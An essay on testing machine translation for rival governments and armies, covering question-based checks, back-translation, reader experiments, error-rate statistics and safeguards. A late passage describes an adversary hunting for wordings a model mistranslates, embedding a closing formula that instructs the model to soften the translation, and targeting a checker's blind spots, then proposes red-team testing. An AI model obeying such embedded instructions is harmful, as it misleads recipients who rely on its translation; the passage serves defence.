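Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, present a program for people who have to send a translation they can't read. AskQE works on one sentence at a time:

1. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and another program discards any that the sentence contradicts.
2. A model uses the list to write questions that the source can answer.
3. Google Translate translates the translation back into the source language, which gives a back-translation.
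4. The model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. The program measures how far each pair of answers agrees, for example by counting shared words, and averages the results.

Suppose the source is "We will reopen the crossing on 3 May if your guards withdraw 500 metres", and the back-translation has "5 kilometres" instead:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Agreement |
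|---|---|---|---|
| When will the crossing reopen? | 3 May | 3 May | 1 |
| Who has to withdraw? | Your guards | Your guards | 1 |
| How far? | 500 metres | 5 kilometres | 0 |

The score is 0.67, and the third row shows the sender what went wrong. But if the translation had turned "will reopen" into "may reopen", all three answers would still match and the score would be a perfect 1. Ki and colleagues found that AskQE had similar trouble with errors that only change the strength of a word, such as "small" becoming "very small". About half of its questions asked for a quantity or a definition, and fewer than 3% asked about consequences. For messages between rivals, people who know the dispute should add their own questions, such as "Are they bound to reopen it?"

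AskQE separates minor planted errors from serious ones well. In COVID-19 texts translated from English into five languages, the average word overlap between answers was 0.82 when the planted error was a misspelling and 0.50 when it changed the meaning. AskQE separated real errors much less clearly. On biomedical translations that professionals had annotated, the average was 0.74 when the errors were negligible and 0.69 when at least one was critical.

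The researchers also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation on a program's advice. AskQE's advice matched the professionals' annotations 76% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the other metrics they tried. When AskQE compared answers by meaning instead of by shared words, the match fell to 64%, so its lead depends on how it compares answers.

Some errors are visible only when sentences are read together, for example when a translator attaches a condition to the wrong promise. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whole paragraphs. In its system, TREQA, a model writes questions about the source or a reference translation and answers them from the translation under test. The model can also compare competing translations first and write questions about their differences. All the tests used translations into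 English, so TREQA needed no back-translation.

One test of TREQA was whether it could pick the translation that experts preferred out of two, where guessing would score 50%. On 180 literary passages from six languages, its best version chose correctly 65% of the time with a reference translation and 58% without one. The best of the metrics trained on human ratings scored 62% and 56%. On a set of translated novels, GEMBA-MQM running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat TREQA in all three languages. TREQA's results are weak, but experts who compare literary translations care about style, which comprehension questions ignore. TREQA might do better on diplomatic notes.

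Some of its questions missed translation errors, and others repeated an error from the translation as if it were a fact. When a model had seen the competing translations and wrote both the questions and the answer key, it tended to copy the answers from whichever translation came first. Having the model answer again from the source or reference alone reduced this bias.

### What back-translation hides

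AskQE depends on back-translation, which can mislead. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that errors in the translation and the back-translation can cancel out, and that a good translation can come back garbled. A garbled back-translation takes some of the sender's time or leads her to rewrite a sentence that was fine. Cancelled errors are more dangerous because she never sees them. The mismatch in the 1979 communiqué might have gone unnoticed this way, since a program could easily translate *chengren* back as "acknowledges".

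Ki and colleagues expected a good back-translator to add errors but seldom to hide those already in the translation. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) tested this on farm machinery manuals translated into 24 languages, in which programs had planted 5,332 errors. The errors included changing a number, removing a "not" and weakening "must" to "should". A small open model translated the manuals back into English, first as released and then after extra training on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer.

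| Back-translation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the planted error | 87% | 67% |
| Shows neither the error nor the original wording | 8% | 10% |
| Restores the original wording | 5% | 23% |
| Shows a weakened obligation | 94% | 30% |
| COMET score on unaltered text | 80.0 | 84.9 |

The first three rows exclude removed conditions. Training improved the model by the usual measure but made it much worse at exposing errors, because it had learned the manufacturer's standard sentences. On unaltered text, 21% of its back-translations matched the English manual word for word, up from 1%. Diplomatic notes also reuse set phrases. If a ministry trained a back-translator on its own archive, the model would probably write "shall" wherever the archive does, regardless of the translation it was given.

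Oksanen also trained the same model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. This direct checker found 91% of the planted errors, including 96% of the weakened obligations, but only 62% of the wrong units. On real Finnish translations, most of its alerts were false.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, defend back-translation. They found that leading models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduced awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up. Their back-translation scores also had a correlation of 0.94 with model rankings on LMArena, where people vote on models' answers. But this correlation comes from six models and concerns which model is better overall. Oksanen cites earlier work in which back-translation scores tracked human ratings of whole systems well but ratings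 of single sentences poorly.

Back-translation does help people who have no better way to check a translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient Google's Chinese translation of emergency-room instructions. Some doctors saw a back-translation, and others saw a quality-estimation program's rating. Doctors who saw the rating made better decisions overall, but those who saw the back-translation caught more of the dangerous errors. The program had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the source.

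*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four ways to help people who knew little or no Spanish decide whether Spanish versions of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a neighbour. The study had 73 participants.

| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| AskQE's questions, with both sets of answers | 76.5% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| A language model's explanation | 69.3% |
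| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% |

Half the translations were safe, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The gap between the top two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best help, people made the wrong decision roughly a quarter of the time. In general, they recognized good translations more reliably than bad ones.

All this helps only a sender who translates her own message. On the hotline, the receiver translated, so a back-translation would have left the White House comparing two Russian texts.

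### Conversations scored by checklist

Comprehension questions mostly test facts. A study from September 2026, Haznitrama and Oh (2026), *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, also tested whether a translated remark does its job in a conversation. The researchers took 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions in three layers:

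- content, such as whether names, quantities and claims survive
- conversational function, such as whether a refusal still sounds like a refusal
- social fit, such as whether the level of courtesy suits the two speakers

Ten systems translated every remark, and a small language model playing the recipient replied to each translation. Gemini then answered the checklist. Every system scored highest on content, lower on function and lowest on social fit. The table averages the ten systems' pass rates over the recurring types of question:

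| Translation into | Content | Function | Social fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 70% | 57% | 51% |
| Bengali | 85% | 72% | 68% |
| Indonesian | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| Korean | 83% | 67% | 56% |

Gemini's scores as judge probably exaggerate this drop. When Haznitrama and Oh adjusted them to match human verdicts, function and social fit rose more than content, so Gemini seems to have scored function and social fit too low.

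The checklist found failures that ordinary metrics missed. Haznitrama and Oh looked at the quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations that each of four metrics rated highest. Between 10% and 12% of these met at most 60% of the checklist's criteria. Of the quarter that each metric rated lowest, 62% to 70% met at least 90% of the criteria. A ministry that used such a metric to approve messages would let some poor translations through and hold back many good ones.

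On about 1,100 difficult scenarios, fuller instructions raised the average pass rate of seven models from 36% with a bare request for a literal translation to 51% with a long brief on the purpose, the situation and the two cultures. Some of that gain comes from the checklist, which rewards fitting the tone to the recipient's culture. The long brief told the models to do this and to translate "liberally", but the bare request told them not to adapt tone or register, so they lost marks for obeying it. Such adaptation can preserve meaning, for example by keeping a greeting friendly, but it may also remove a protest by fitting it to local manners.

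The study provides little direct evidence about diplomacy because its dialogue is scripted and many of the subtitles are translations from a third language. The researchers could not find annotators fluent in both languages of each pair, so native speakers of the target language checked Gemini's verdicts without seeing the source, and they agreed with 75% of them. The simulated recipients replied, but the score came from the checklist, and nobody compared their replies with the ones they would have given to the original.

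The researchers also reworded some criteria so that the correct answer changed from yes to no. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 97% to 39%, apparently because it tends to answer yes. A checklist for a model judge should therefore include questions whose correct answer is no.

### An experiment with expert readers

A test for messages between rivals needs real readers who choose real replies. The United States military built a similar test for Arabic. In *ILR-Based MT Comprehension Test with Multi-Level Questions*, Jones, Herzog and colleagues (2007) gave 49 English speakers translations of 24 Arabic documents. For each document, readers were randomly assigned either a professional translation or a machine translation. Two experts wrote the comprehension questions without looking at the machine translations, and graded the answers without knowing which version each reader had seen.

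Readers of the professional translations answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for readers of the machine translations. On the hardest questions, which concerned implications, opinions and hypotheses, the scores were 88% and 51%. The machine translation systems date from 2006, so these results don't show how well current models perform. The design is still sound. *Using United States government language proficiency standards for MT evaluation* (2011) describes a series of such tests that also covered Chinese.

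The number of errors in a passage predicted comprehension poorly. One broadcast needed few corrections, but it had lost a person's name, and nobody could answer the question about it. Instructions for a foot massage needed corrections amounting to about half the text, yet every reader understood that the massage starts with oil.

A version for governments would add the choice of a reply:

1. Recruit diplomats or analysts from the recipient's side who read both languages well, and draw lots to decide who reads the source and who reads the rendering.
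2. Hide which text is the original. Half the messages should start out in each language, without letterheads, so that a reader of an English text can't tell whether it is a translation.
3. Have other diplomats write the questions and the possible replies before anyone sees a rendering.
4. Give all readers the same earlier messages and briefing papers.
5. Ask each reader the factual questions, then what the sender intends, then which reply to send and why.

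Random assignment matters because officials who know Russian may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as sympathy for Moscow or years of experience. Using only bilingual readers also lets everyone answer the same questionnaire in the same language, but most people read one language better than the other. A third group reading a translation that several linguists have agreed on would show how much of any difference comes from this imbalance.

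Suppose a navy writes: "Our exercise in the strait ends on 9 June. We trust that your ships will keep their present distance until then." The model renders "We trust that your ships will keep" as "Your ships must keep". Sixty experts read each version, and all of them give the correct date. Their replies differ:

| Reply | Readers of the source | Readers of the rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to keep the distance | 30 | 12 |
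| Agree, and state that there is no obligation | 21 | 18 |
| Protest, but keep the distance | 8 | 23 |
| Send ships closer | 1 | 7 |

The total variation distance is 0.35, and chance alone would give about 0.10 with groups of this size. The factual questions show no problem. The last row should worry the ministry most, but it is the least certain, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The organisers need more readers, or several messages with the same kind of error, to measure how often a rare and dangerous reply occurs.

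### Objections

Two readers can choose the same reply for different reasons. Suppose a government offers to return "the wounded prisoners" and the rendering omits "wounded". Readers of the original and readers of the rendering both accept, and the dispute starts only when some of the prisoners are not returned. The organisers therefore ask about facts and reasons as well as the reply. They can also ask about the next step, such as "What will you do if only the wounded come back?" If the two groups agree on the facts, the reasons and what they would do in each likely case, any remaining difference in understanding will rarely do harm.

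Agreement can also come from guessing, as it probably did with the foot massage. To check for this, the organisers should give the questions to a few experts who have the briefing papers but not the message. A question they can answer correctly doesn't test the translation.

Another objection is that readers vary. Experts disagree about the same text, and a president may not react like any of them. Disagreement among experts matters little if each reader sees many messages, some in the source and some in the rendering, because a hawkish analyst then affects the results for both about equally. Predicting the president's reaction is harder. Mock jurors reacted to hedges differently depending on which language they knew better, and a leader woken at night may differ from a calm analyst in other ways too. The organisers can recruit people who have briefed the leader, and they can treat any dangerous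 reply that the rendering makes more common as a warning, even if few readers choose it. Neither step shows what a particular leader will do.

A recipient may also want a softened text. A prime minister who knows she has a temper might ask for her rival's letters without the insults, and a mediator might do this for both sides. Some softening is good translation, as with the king who "graciously consented" to read a letter, and it would score well in the experiment. But if the sender meant to be rude, readers on his own side would notice, and a polite version would widen the gap between their understanding and the recipient's.

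The prime minister can agree to read a gentler letter, but she can't agree on behalf of the sender, who may be relying on his anger to warn her. She would also be answering a letter he didn't write. Her staff can give her a calm summary, labelled as one, and keep a faithful version beside it for whoever drafts the reply. If both governments have asked a mediator to soften their messages, softening is part of the job, as long as it is even-handed.

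## Building a test for a high-stakes channel

Suppose two armies on opposite shores of a lake have kept a cease-fire for two years. Each sends the other about three letters a week, and their liaison offices want a language model to translate the letters. On 2 May the northern army writes: "Our engineers will enter the buffer zone on 4 May to repair the dam. They will be unarmed. We ask you to hold your fire until they have left." The southern army answers the next day: "Your engineers may enter between 6 a.m. and noon. If armed men come with them, we shall treat this as a breach. We will answer your other requests in due course."

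A test for this channel should estimate how often the model makes a critical error in such letters and show how it distorts the others. The two offices should agree on the messages, the questions and the pass marks before anyone sees a translation, because afterwards each will want the pass marks that suit it.

### Choosing the messages

The offices first decide what counts as a critical error. ISO's *Translation services* (2023), the final draft of the international standard for evaluating translations, defines a critical error as one that prevents a translation from fulfilling its purpose. The client and the translation company can decide together which errors meet that definition, according to ATC's *What is ISO 5060 2024*, a guide from a British association of translation companies.

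At the lake, an error is critical if it could get somebody shot or make a reader believe that the cease-fire is over. Annotators will apply this definition more consistently if the offices turn it into concrete questions, such as "Can the engineers cross at 3 p.m.?" Even careful judges can disagree on a broad question. When Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual people whether Spanish versions of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share, the five agreed only moderately (kappa 0.45).

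The archive holds about 300 letters in each direction. Only these letters can support an estimate of the error rate, because they show what the channel normally carries. But two quiet years will have produced few ultimatums, and a mistranslated ultimatum could do the most harm. The offices therefore also write letters for the situations they fear, such as a shooting or a missed deadline, and report the results for those letters separately.

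Some of the constructed letters should contain rare technical words. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. On a 100-point scale, the translations of a general medical treatise averaged 95 and those of a drug manual averaged 80. The manual's average was low mainly because all three models did very badly on two passages full of rare terms. At the lake, the names of fuses and sluice gates could cause the same trouble.

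Neither office should publish its letters, because models may later be trained on them. A few implausibly high scores made Bansal and colleagues suspect that the systems they tested had been trained on some of the public test sentences. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) accepts test sets from outsiders and returns translations by all the competing systems, which would be a cheap way to compare models. But it makes every submitted source sentence public (WMT, 2026), so an army could submit only invented letters and would need new ones for its own test.

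### Pairs for each component

Drafters then turn the exchange into minimal pairs. The model translates both versions in each pair, and readers who see only one translation answer a question about it.

| Component | Source | Changed source | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | "They will be unarmed." | "They will be armed." | Will the engineers carry weapons? |
| Force | "We ask you to hold your fire." | "We warn you to hold your fire." | Does the writer threaten anything? |
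| Firmness | "We will answer your other requests." | "We hope to answer your other requests." | If no answer comes, has the south broken a promise? |
| Deliberate ambiguity | "a breach" | "the end of the cease-fire" | What will the south do if armed men come? |
| Completeness | The whole letter | The letter without its last sentence | Can the north expect another answer? |
| Equal treatment | A letter headed as coming from the north | The same letter headed as coming from the south | How hostile is the writer? |

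The answers should differ between the two versions in every row except the last, which is the name-swap test.

Drafters also need pairs in which only the translation changes, to test whether annotators and checking programs notice errors. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a quick way to make them, in which an AI system inserts a defined error into a sound translation and native speakers confirm that the error is there. The guidelines summarized in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) suggest checking annotators' competence with a set that contains known errors. In the lake case, anyone who doesn't notice that "unarmed" has been translated as "armed" should not judge the real letters.

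### Running the test

The offices test the exact model, instruction and temperature setting they intend to use, and repeat the test when any of these changes. They must also test translation in both directions, because a model may translate much better one way than the other.

A model can word the same letter differently on each run, so it translates every letter five times. That gives 1,500 translations in each direction, but not 1,500 independent trials, because a letter that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two translations of the same letter (1 if they always succeed or fail together), then $m$ translations of each of $n$ letters are worth about

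$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

letters translated once. With 300 letters, five runs and a correlation of 0.8, that is 357. The extra runs add little to the sample size, but they expose errors that turn up in only one run out of five. The simplest rule is to count letters, and to fail a letter if any of its five translations contains a critical error.

At least two annotators who know both languages and the dispute mark each translation separately, without knowing which side it came from, and then settle their differences. Zainaldin and colleagues used this procedure on all 60 of their translations. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes free annotation software with practice tasks and attention checks, which an office could run on its own computers. Zouhar and Kocmi also found that 55 of 82 recent papers on translation models reported no human evaluation, so a developer's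 published scores may rest on automatic metrics alone.

The set has 3,000 translations. At the Yandex researchers' rate of about $4.90 per passage, having one annotator go through the set once would cost about $14,700, not including security clearance. The reader experiment, in which officials choose a reply, is too slow to run on every translation, so the offices can keep it for perhaps 30 of the most delicate letters.

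The results might look like this, with invented figures. "Southbound" letters are those from the northern army to the southern one.

| Component | Measure | Southbound | Northbound | Worst translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Letters with a wrong fact | 1 of 300 | 3 of 300 | "between 6 a.m. and noon" became "after 6 a.m." (critical) |
| Force | Distance between readers' answers | 0.07 | 0.08 | "We ask you to hold your fire" became "Hold your fire" |
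| Firmness | Signed shift for "may" | +0.1 | +0.9 | "We may send an observer" became "We will send an observer" |
| Deliberate ambiguity | Entropy lost | 0.05 bits | 0.20 bits | "a breach" became "the end of the cease-fire" (critical) |
| Completeness | Letters missing a point | 2 of 300 | 2 of 300 | One of two assurances is missing |
| Equal treatment | Signed shift in hostility | 0.0 | +0.6 | A reminder became a reproach |

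Northbound translation fails because of two critical errors. A translation that leaves out noon could send the engineers into the zone at 3 p.m., when the southern guards expect nobody. Translation also makes the southern army's letters harsher, while the northern army's letters keep their original tone (last row).

### Why critical errors need a limit of their own

A scoring formula that spreads penalties over the length of a text makes a critical error look smaller as the text grows. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) explains how the Parliament marks samples of its translators' work. A critical error costs 1,500 penalty points, a major one 150 and a minor one 50, and each type of error can have its own weight. The formula divides the total by the number of characters in the sample, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100. With a weight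 of 1 and no other mistakes, one critical error has this effect:

| Length of the sample | Final mark |
|---|---|
| 1,500 characters | 0 |
| 6,000 characters | 75 |
| 15,000 characters | 90 |
| 30,000 characters | 95 |

The guards read the same wrong hour in all four cases.

Zainaldin and colleagues measured the effect of a separate limit on critical errors. They first passed any translation that scored at least 87 out of 100, then applied a stricter rule that also failed any translation with a critical error. Passes fell from 48 of 60 to 39, so nine translations had scored at least 87 despite containing an error that the researchers thought made the whole passage untrustworthy. They recommend the stricter rule for readers who can't check the original, which would include a general with no linguist available.

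Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) describe automatic failure as common practice in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, which presents the current version of MQM. But they also warn that linguists disagree far more about single sentences than about long samples. If one annotator's opinion can fail a system, the result may depend on who the annotator was. That is another reason to use concrete questions and two annotators who must settle their differences.

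Every translator eventually makes a critical error, so a test that fails a model over a single one will fail everyone if it runs long enough. To judge a whole system, the offices should set the highest error rate they can accept and work out how many letters they need to test to show that the system is below it. A limit of zero still makes sense for an individual letter, because nobody should deliver one with a known critical error.

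### How many clean letters are enough

If a model makes a critical error in a share $p$ of letters, the chance that $n$ letters in a row are clean is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, the offices can rule out any rate at which such luck would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left, called the 95% upper bound, solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 letters the bound is about 1%, and the clean southbound result shows no more than that. At 156 letters a year, an error rate of 1% would give a 79% chance of at least one critical error that year. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean letters, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still give a 14% chance of at least one critical error each year.

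| Upper bound on the error rate | Clean letters needed | Time to collect them at three a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 years |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 10 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 19 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 192 years |

The offices can't wait 19 years, so most letters in a larger test will be constructed, and the bound will hold only for letters like those.

Requiring a test with no critical errors can also reject good systems. A model with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 makes a third as many critical errors as the 1-in-1,000 limit allows, yet it would fail a test of 3,000 letters 63% of the time. If the offices accept one failure, they need about 4,700 letters for the same bound, and the model's chance of passing rises from 37% to 53%. If they accept two, they need about 6,300, and its chance is 65%. Lommel and colleagues point out that factories have long dealt with this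 trade-off between what inspectors call the producer's risk (rejecting a good batch) and the consumer's risk (accepting a bad one). The offices must choose the allowed number of failures before the test starts, because testing more letters after each failure until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the bound.

### What a checking program adds

Suppose the armies now negotiate a permanent peace and exchange 2,000 sentences, with an average of one critical error per 500 sentences. The text is expected to contain four critical errors, and the chance of at least one is $1-(1-1/500)^{2000}$, or 98%. A program that catches 90% of critical errors leaves 0.4 on average, so there is a 33% chance that at least one gets through. If it also flags 5% of the sentences without critical errors, it raises about 100 false alarms along with 3.6 true ones. About one alarm in 29 is real, and a linguist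 who is used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, recommend plotting a checker's catch rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Users can then pick the threshold that suits the job. For the 2,000 sentences, the choice might look like this:

| Setting | Errors caught | Sound sentences flagged | False alarms | Chance that an error gets through |
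|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0% | 0% | 0 | 98% |
| Normal | 90% | 5% | 100 | 33% |
| Strict | 97% | 20% | 400 | 11% |

At five minutes per alarm, the linguists need about 34 hours to handle the alarms from the strict setting, which is manageable over months of talks but impossible on a night when shots have been fired.

The offices also have to measure the catch rate, and a small test gives only a rough estimate. A checker that finds 90 of 100 planted errors could have a true catch rate of about 83%, which would raise the chance that an error gets through from 33% to about 50%.

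Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, and errors seem harder to find in good translations than in poor ones. Garland and Berger measured how often a checker rates a faulty sentence below a sound one, where guessing gives 0.5. On Chinese–English translations from 2023, the checker MetricX scored 0.81 on the worst of three translation systems and 0.72 on the best. They conclude that checkers will have more trouble as translation improves. Their study counted errors of every kind, and checkers have improved since 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how well checkers find critical errors today.

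A threshold that works for one kind of text may fail for another. In the experiment with doctors, Mehandru and colleagues chose their threshold using 125 sentences from simulated conversations, then applied it to written hospital instructions, where the program let some dangerous translations through. The armies should set the threshold using their own letters.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas treat each sentence or letter as an independent draw, but Lommel and colleagues point out that translation errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. Errors were strongly clustered in the Galen study, where 60 translations contained 62 critical errors. If the errors had fallen at random, about 21 translations would have had none, but at least 39 had none. The drug manual's three hardest passages accounted for most of the errors.

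When errors cluster, the chance that the peace talks contain at least one is lower than 98%, but a document with one error tends to have several. Clustering also makes a test less informative than its size suggests, since 3,000 error-free sentences from 150 letters are weaker evidence than 3,000 error-free letters. Counting letters instead of sentences helps, but letters about the same incident share vocabulary, so errors may cluster across them too.

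The formulas also assume that the test letters resemble those the channel will carry. That assumption fails in a crisis, because officers write in a hurry about things that have never happened before. The offices can partly correct for this by testing with letters from past crises elsewhere, or with replies that officers write under a time limit in an exercise.

Error-rate calculations fail when an adversary chooses the letters. Suppose the southern army uses the same commercial model as the northern one. A southern officer can privately try thousands of wordings, and if the error rate is 1 in 1,000, he has a 95% chance of finding a critical error within 3,000 attempts. He can then send that wording when it helps him. His letter might promise to "hold" a hill in a way that the model renders as "hold back from" it. If the northern army complains, he can point to his own text, which is accurate.

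He can also write text that steers the model, such as a closing formula that works as an instruction to soften the translation. If he knows which checker the other side uses, he can look for an error that it misses, and its 90% catch rate no longer applies. So each office needs an attacking team that has the same model and instruction and a fixed number of days to find letters that a native speaker thinks natural but the model translates wrongly. The useful result is how many attempts the team needed. Keeping the instruction secret makes the attack harder, but the attacker can often guess the model and test against several instructions.

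### Comparing the safeguards

Testing lowers the chance of a critical error and can't remove it, so the channel also needs ways to catch errors in live letters.

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original travels with the translation | Any error, once a linguist compares them | Every error, until then |
| The translator marks alternatives | Lost ambiguity and choices that grammar forces | Mistakes that the translator doesn't suspect |
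| The sender confirms the translation | Wrong facts, reversed negations and missing points | Changes of tone, and errors that back-translation hides |
| A second system translates the letter | Slips that only one model makes | Mistakes that both models make |
| An interpreter from each side reads it | Changes of force and firmness, and a lean towards one side | Whatever both overlook in a hurry |

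Sending the original, as both governments did on the hotline, takes almost no effort, and a linguist can't check the translation without it. Having the original would also stop the officer with the "hold the hill" letter, if a northern linguist reads it before the northern army acts.

Confirmation by the sender works best for facts. When Ki and colleagues gave people back-translations or question-and-answer tables, the aids led them to change a right decision to a wrong one in 7% to 8% of cases. A language model's written explanation did so in 13%, so a sender should compare the two texts rather than rely only on a model's opinion of them. Between rivals, confirmation also lets the sender take back a threat by calling it a translation error. The offices can limit this by letting the sender correct the translation but not the original, and by keeping both versions.

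A second system gives much less protection than it would if its errors were independent of the first's. If two models each made a critical error in one sentence out of 500, independently, both would get the same sentence wrong only once in 250,000. But if the second model fails on half of the sentences the first gets wrong, both fail once in 1,000. In the Galen study, two passages with respectable average scores still contained critical errors from all three models. A program that compares the translations will flag a sentence where the models make different mistakes, but it will miss the error if they choose the same wrong word, which is more likely when they have learned from much the same text.

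Interpreters are the only safeguard in the table that can readily judge whether "we shall treat this as a breach" sounds as firm in the other language. Two are better than one because each has a reason to protest when a translation hurts her own side. In the Yandex study of English–Russian translations, however, one expert found only 65% of the severe errors that another had marked. If each interpreter caught 65% and their misses were independent, about 12% of severe errors would get past both, which is slightly worse than the checker with a 90% catch rate. The real share is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. The strongest arrangement combines methods that fail for different reasons, with a program to compare digits, dates and negations, which tired people overlook, and people to judge force and tone.

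Professional bodies have asked for human supervision. ITI (2025), the British institute of translators and interpreters, advises using generative AI "with extreme caution in high-stakes settings". NRPSI (2026), which keeps the British register of public service interpreters, calls for human oversight in such settings, and FIT, the international federation of translators, opposes replacing interpreters with unsupervised machines. These bodies represent people whose jobs are at stake, but their case for supervision is statistically sound, because a test of 300 letters that finds no errors can't justify sending the 301st without a person reading it. The ISO standard is of limited help with live talks because it covers only evaluation by people and excludes interpreting.

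EULITA, the European association of legal interpreters and translators, asks who answers for a mistake. Software companies accept little or no liability, or limit it to the licence fee, while a qualified human translator is responsible for her work. If an error got the engineers killed, responsibility would matter much more than compensation, because each army would blame the other. The armies should therefore agree in advance that only the original message binds its sender, and that an army which acts on an unchecked translation is responsible for the result. They should also agree that either side may ask what a sentence means before it shoots, without the other treating the question as a provocation.
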